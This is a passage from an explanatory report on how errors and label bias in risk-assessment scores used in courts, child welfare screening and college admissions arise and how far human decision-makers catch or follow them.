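A model can be biased against a group without data on who belongs to it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that risk assessment instruments do not use race as an input, but they do use criminal records, which depend partly on policing. If two people have each committed five offences but the second is policed more heavily, the first might have two offences on record and the second three. The longer record raises the second person's score. Age can have a similar effect, because black defendants in American data tend to be younger than white ones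 and most instruments treat youth as a sign of risk.

More data would not solve the problem, because it would only give the developers a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. With 100 people from the second group, the recorded rate could easily come out anywhere from about 10% to 26%. With 100,000, it would almost certainly be within half a percentage point of 18%.

An uncertainty warning would probably not appear either. Although thin data can make a model visibly unsure, label bias can leave it confident in a wrong estimate. An estimate of 18% has an entropy of 0.68, well below the 0.9 threshold used in earlier examples. Training several models and checking whether they disagree would not help, because they would all learn from the same arrests. Sargeant and colleagues acknowledge that a warning conveys the state of the model, not how well its prediction matches reality.

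The usual tests of accuracy would miss this bias because they also rely on rearrests. An auditor would find that the model predicted 12% for the first group and 18% for the second, and that police rearrested them at exactly those rates, so the model would appear perfectly calibrated within each group. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi therefore place more confidence in studies of outcomes that depend less on policing, such as missed court dates. A tool that passed such a test could still be biased when it predicted new crimes.

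Judges' past decisions can also distort the data, because developers can observe reoffending only among the people whom courts released. Strict treatment in the past could therefore make a group look safer than it is. Suppose half of the people with a certain record have a supportive family and 20% of them reoffend, while the other half have no such support and 60% of them reoffend. The instrument doesn't record family support. If judges released everyone, the data would show a reoffending rate of 40%. If they detained everyone without support, the data would show 20%, and the instrument would underestimate the risk of unsupported people in future. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that studies of risk instruments rarely discuss this kind of distortion.

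### Evidence on accuracy for different groups

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a systematic review of 11 studies of pretrial tools, which found that predictive validity was generally similar across racial and ethnic groups, though three studies found lower validity for defendants of colour.

Sargeant and colleagues cite studies in which COMPAS overpredicted reoffending for black and Hispanic people, underpredicted it for white people and put too many women in the high-risk categories. But they write that COMPAS meets one standard of calibration between groups for both gender and ethnicity.

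Findings like these can conflict because researchers mean different things by equal accuracy. Some ask how often people with a high-risk label are rearrested. Others ask how often people who are not rearrested had received the label. A tool can treat two groups equally on the first measure and very unequally on the second, as in this invented example with 1,000 people in each group:

| | Group A | Group B |
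|---|---|---|
| Labelled high risk | 500 | 200 |
| Rearrested among those labelled high risk | 275 (55%) | 110 (55%) |
| Rearrested among everyone else | 100 of 500 (20%) | 160 of 800 (20%) |
| Labelled high risk among those not rearrested | 225 of 625 (36%) | 90 of 730 (12%) |

In both groups, 55% of the people labelled high-risk are rearrested. But among people who are not rearrested, those in Group A are three times as likely to have been labelled high-risk as those in Group B. The difference arises because Group A has a higher overall rearrest rate (37.5%, compared with 27%). Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain that when these rates differ, no imperfect model can equalise both measures. They add that the review based its reassuring conclusion on the first measure and might have reached a different one using the second.

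The 55% is more useful to a judge deciding how much weight to give a label, because it means she has no reason to discount the label for only one group. The 36% and 12% matter more for deciding whether a court should use the tool at all, because they show who is harmed by its mistakes.

Neither measure would reveal label bias, because both use rearrest as a stand-in for reoffending. Part of the gap between 37.5% and 27% could come from differences in policing, but the table can't show whether it does.

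### Wrong facts and equally accurate models

A score can also be wrong because someone entered a wrong fact. The 22-year-old accused of stealing a car had 10 points on the PSA, and 3 of them came from a pending charge. If prosecutors had already dropped that charge but the court's records still listed it, his correct total would be 7. The PSA's formula would give no sign of the mistake, but his lawyer would probably know about it, and the judge could check it in a minute.

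Even with correct inputs, two equally accurate models can disagree about the same person. Suppose two models each label 1,000 people as high or low risk, and each gets 700 right. They never disagree if they make the same 300 mistakes, but they disagree about 600 people if none of their mistakes overlap. Their 70% accuracy doesn't show how often they disagree.

Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, measured this kind of disagreement at a selective American university. They built two models to predict which applicants the university would admit, using the same method and kinds of information. They trained one on a single year of applications and the other on that year and the one before. When tested on other applicants, the models had AUCs that differed by only about 0.01, but they put 73.2% of 19,545 applicants in different deciles.

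In about 45% of these disagreements, the two scores were only one decile apart, but about a fifth of all applicants had scores that differed by three deciles or more. On COMPAS, a difference of three could raise a medium score of 5 to a high score of 8. The scores differed least for the strongest and weakest applicants and most for those in the middle. The second model also gave somewhat higher scores to applicants from under-represented minorities and to those whose parents had not been to college, so a seemingly technical choice about which years to include affected some groups more than others.

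Greene, Shmueli and colleagues (2020), in *Forks Over Knives*, call this problem "predictive inconsistency" and trace it to the many reasonable choices developers make when they gather data, build a model and put it to use. Their court example is *State v. Gordon*, an Iowa case in which the sentencing report included results from two tools. A tool with three risk categories rated Gordon as high-risk for another sexual offence, while one with five categories rated him as average risk.

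If the report had included only the first tool, the judge would have seen a high-risk label and no sign that another tool rated Gordon differently. The conflict doesn't show that anyone miscalculated a score, or that the word "high" lengthened his sentence. The two tools might even have given him similar chances of reoffending under different labels.

Greene and colleagues propose that developers document the reasonable alternatives to each of their choices and recalculate a person's score under each one. A judge might then learn that a man's estimated risk ranges from 35% to 60% depending on developers' choices that have nothing to do with him. The true range could be wider, because nobody can test every reasonable alternative. If every version were trained on arrest data, the range would not measure label bias.

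### How often a wrong label changes the sentence

The effect of a wrong label depends on its pass-through, the share of decisions that the label changes. Suppose 100 defendants wrongly receive a high-risk label. If 20 of them would get a strict sentence without the label and 30 get one with it, the pass-through is 10%:

pass-through = share sentenced strictly with the label − share the same people would have without it

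The calculation gives a net result, so if the label somehow made judges more lenient towards 2 of the 100, it must have made them stricter towards 12.

How much biased data affects sentences depends on pass-through. In the policing example, all 1,000 people in the second group were labeled high-risk, while none of the equally dangerous people in the first group were. With a pass-through of 10%, the second group would receive 100 more strict sentences than the first. Researchers found a pass-through of 6% near the cut-offs in Virginia and 14% near those in the mid-Atlantic city. At those rates, the second group would receive 60 or 140 more strict sentences.

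This calculation assumes that pass-through is the same for every kind of label and defendant, which is doubtful. Judges might catch some wrong labels, which would make pass-through lower for errors than for correct scores. Pass-through might also be higher for some groups of defendants. In Green and Chen's experiment, scores that were higher than people's own estimates had more influence when the defendant was black.

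A wrong label that sends someone to jail may harm him again if police arrest him later, because a prior sentence to incarceration adds two points to a person's PSA total. Sargeant and colleagues also note that people who receive strict sentences may face closer supervision after release. Supervision makes officials more likely to detect any new offence, and the records may become training data for the next model.

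Pass-through could approach 100% where a rule ties an outcome to a score and leaves officials little discretion. PATTERN, the US Bureau of Prisons' risk tool, comes closer to this than a sentencing tool does, because a prisoner's risk category helps determine whether he can use earned credits towards earlier release. *Federal Prisons*, a report by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), makes several recommendations for improving the bureau's data collection. These are a reason to check the scores, but they don't show that a wrong score kept anyone in prison longer.

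### Miscalculated guidelines in Maryland

The most direct evidence on how judges respond to errors comes from *Sentencing Guidelines and Judicial Discretion* (Bushway, Owens and Piehl, 2012). Maryland has advisory sentencing guidelines, and court professionals use a worksheet to calculate the recommended sentence. The researchers found cases in the state's circuit courts in which the recommendation did not match the facts, apparently because someone had made a mistake.

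These mistakes let the researchers separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the crime. A judge who follows the guidelines might simply agree with them. But suppose two men commit similar robberies, and a worksheet error lowers the recommended sentence for one of them by a year. If the judge gives him a shorter sentence, the recommendation is the likely reason. The comparison works as long as the mistakes were unrelated to what the judges wanted, which the researchers think was the case.

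The recommendations affected sentences for drug and violent crimes, although judges were free to ignore them. For violent crimes, judges seemed eager to follow recommendations that were mistakenly low, but they discounted those that were mistakenly high. Bushway and colleagues found no such asymmetry for drug and property crimes, which are simpler and more common.

This is good evidence that scoring errors have changed real sentences. But for violent crimes, where a high-risk label would matter most, the errors affected sentences mainly when they favoured the defendant. Perhaps judges thought the correct recommendations were too harsh, and a mistakenly low one let them be lenient while still appearing to follow the guidelines. Virginia's sex offender tool may also have let judges give the sentences they preferred while appearing to follow the guidelines.

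Maryland's judges could also compare the recommended sentence with the crime and with their sense of what such crimes usually receive, a check that a judge with a risk score lacks. An experienced judge would notice if the recommendation for an ordinary robbery were 15 years, but a 60% chance of reoffending would seem plausible for most defendants with a long record, even if the correct figure were 40%.

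Errors were less common for offences that came up often, and among professionals who completed more worksheets. Practice therefore seems to help people avoid errors, but these findings don't show whether it helps judges notice them.

The effect on time in prison was smaller than the effect on sentences, because parole boards offset much of it. Where no parole board reviews the case, there is one fewer chance to correct a mistake that affected the sentence.

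### Wrong scores at a child welfare hotline

A technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, created an accidental test of wrong risk scores. Workers at the county's child welfare hotline decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect need an investigation. Since August 2016, a tool has scored calls for them from 1 to 20, based on the predicted chances that officials will remove a child from the home or that someone will call about the child again. If the predicted chance of removal is high enough, the tool labels the call a "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close it without an investigation.

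For a time, the county's software wrongly returned zeros for some of the tool's inputs. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with those workers had seen. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right, but some were far off. The researchers' data covered 11,802 calls from before and after the tool's introduction, excluding calls that the law required the county to investigate.

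Workers investigated 66% of the calls that carried the mandatory label and 57% of those that carried it by mistake. They therefore rejected wrong labels more often than right ones, even though they needed permission to reject a label, but they still accepted more than half of the wrong ones.

That 57% is a rate of agreement. It doesn't measure how often the label changed a decision, because nobody knows how many of these calls the workers would have investigated without it. The county investigated about 45% of calls overall. If workers would have investigated the wrongly labelled calls at that same rate without the label, it changed about 12 decisions in every 100. The true figure was probably lower, since most wrong scores were close to the right ones, so these calls were likely riskier than average.

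Workers seemed to correct scores that were too low much more reliably. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. This seems to have been good judgment, because social workers who visited the families opened a case for more than half of the underestimated calls in this range, compared with 15% of the others.

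When scores were too high, workers clearly corrected them only at the top of the scale. They may have found it harder to dismiss a warning about a child than to add one. The overestimates may also have been smaller on average, leaving less to correct, and this comparison did not separate small errors from large ones.

The workers could hear what the caller said and look up the family's history in the county's records, which still showed the correct facts. A worker who relied mainly on these would have made the right decision more often than one who followed the score, even without suspecting that the score was wrong.

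De-Arteaga and colleagues found that workers did use the scores, because their decisions followed the tool's assessments more closely after its introduction. Among calls that warranted the mandatory label, the share that workers investigated rose from 58% to 71%. But within this group, workers were about as likely to investigate when the displayed score was more than 12 points too low. Either the new tool also led workers to examine the records more closely, or these families' histories were so worrying that a low score could not reassure workers.

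De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that hotline workers had the original information, had time to inspect it, and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. New workers who had always had a score might not do as well, so the researchers suggest that training could teach them to use the other records. Many judges also gained experience before they saw a risk score, but new judges in courts that already use one will start without that experience.

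The tool also showed only a score, not the facts behind it. A list of those facts might have helped workers notice the false zeros, but they might equally have trusted the list and stopped opening the original records. Bail reports that print the defendant's record beside the score, like those in the mid-Atlantic city, carry the same risk when the printed record is wrong.

A mistaken investigation is intrusive, but it can end quickly once a social worker finds nothing wrong, while a strict sentence usually has no such early check. Judges therefore have a stronger reason than hotline workers to question a score that is too high, though they may also fear being blamed for ignoring it.

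### Two scores for the same college applicant

Lee and colleagues used their two admissions models to test whether the arbitrary part of a score affects decisions. For each application, they randomly chose which model's score to show the admissions officers, who didn't know which model it came from. Neither model was known to be worse than the other, so the experiment was easier to defend ethically than one with deliberately false scores.

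The models' scores differed for 14,305 applicants. The university admitted about 4.4% of those for whom officers saw the higher score and about 4.0% of those for whom they saw the lower one. The difference of 0.42 percentage points could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21). Lee and colleagues conclude that the choice of score shown to officers had little effect on decisions.

The result is less decisive than it sounds because the university admitted so few of these applicants. The data are compatible with an effect of up to about 1 percentage point. That pass-through would be tiny compared with the 10% in the earlier example, but it would raise an applicant's chance of admission by a quarter, from 4% to 5%.

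Two further checks support the researchers' conclusion. Large disagreements between the models did not have larger effects than small ones, as they should have if officers had followed the scores. When the second model gave the higher score, showing that score appeared to help applicants if the gap was four deciles but hurt them if it was five, which looks like chance. The researchers also found no clear effect among applicants whom at least one model placed in the top two deciles, where admission was more likely.

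The officers may have paid little attention to the scores, or they may have used them but treated a difference of a decile or two as unimportant. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. The difference matters for judges because a judge who ignores scores is unaffected by their errors, while one who discounts only small differences could still follow a score that is badly wrong.

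Rising application numbers had left the officers short of time, and Lee and colleagues point out that strong anchoring under time pressure should have produced a visible effect. But the study did not vary how much time officers had. The scores were also only a rough guide to which applications deserved attention. They came with no recommendation, and no rule required officers to justify departing from them. A high-risk label in court often carries more weight. Courts could use the same design to measure that weight by randomly showing judges one of two equally accurate risk scores.

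### Which errors a judge could catch

The judges in Maryland and the hotline workers in Allegheny County seem to have erred in opposite directions. The judges let through mistakes that were too lenient towards violent offenders, while the workers let through more of the scores that overstated the risk to a child. One possible explanation for both results is that people accept an error more readily when it supports what they already wanted to do, or when it leads to the mistake they fear less. If so, a judge inclined towards prison would be the least likely to question a wrong high-risk label. Neither study tested this explanation, and the two jobs differ in many other ways.

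In all three studies, people also had a good chance of overcoming the error. Maryland's judges knew the facts of the crime, the hotline workers could look up the correct records, and the admissions officers had essays and letters of recommendation. A judge has a similar chance if a risk score is wrong because of an outdated charge or a missing fact about the defendant's life, but she needs enough time to find the correct information and needs to know that it could change the score.

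Checking the case file may not reveal label bias, because the file reflects the same policing as the score. Suppose a judge doubts a high-risk prediction and checks it against the defendant's criminal record. She finds three previous arrests, which seem to confirm the prediction. The file doesn't show that someone from a less heavily policed neighbourhood who had committed the same offences would have only two. Her check could therefore leave her more confident in a biased prediction.
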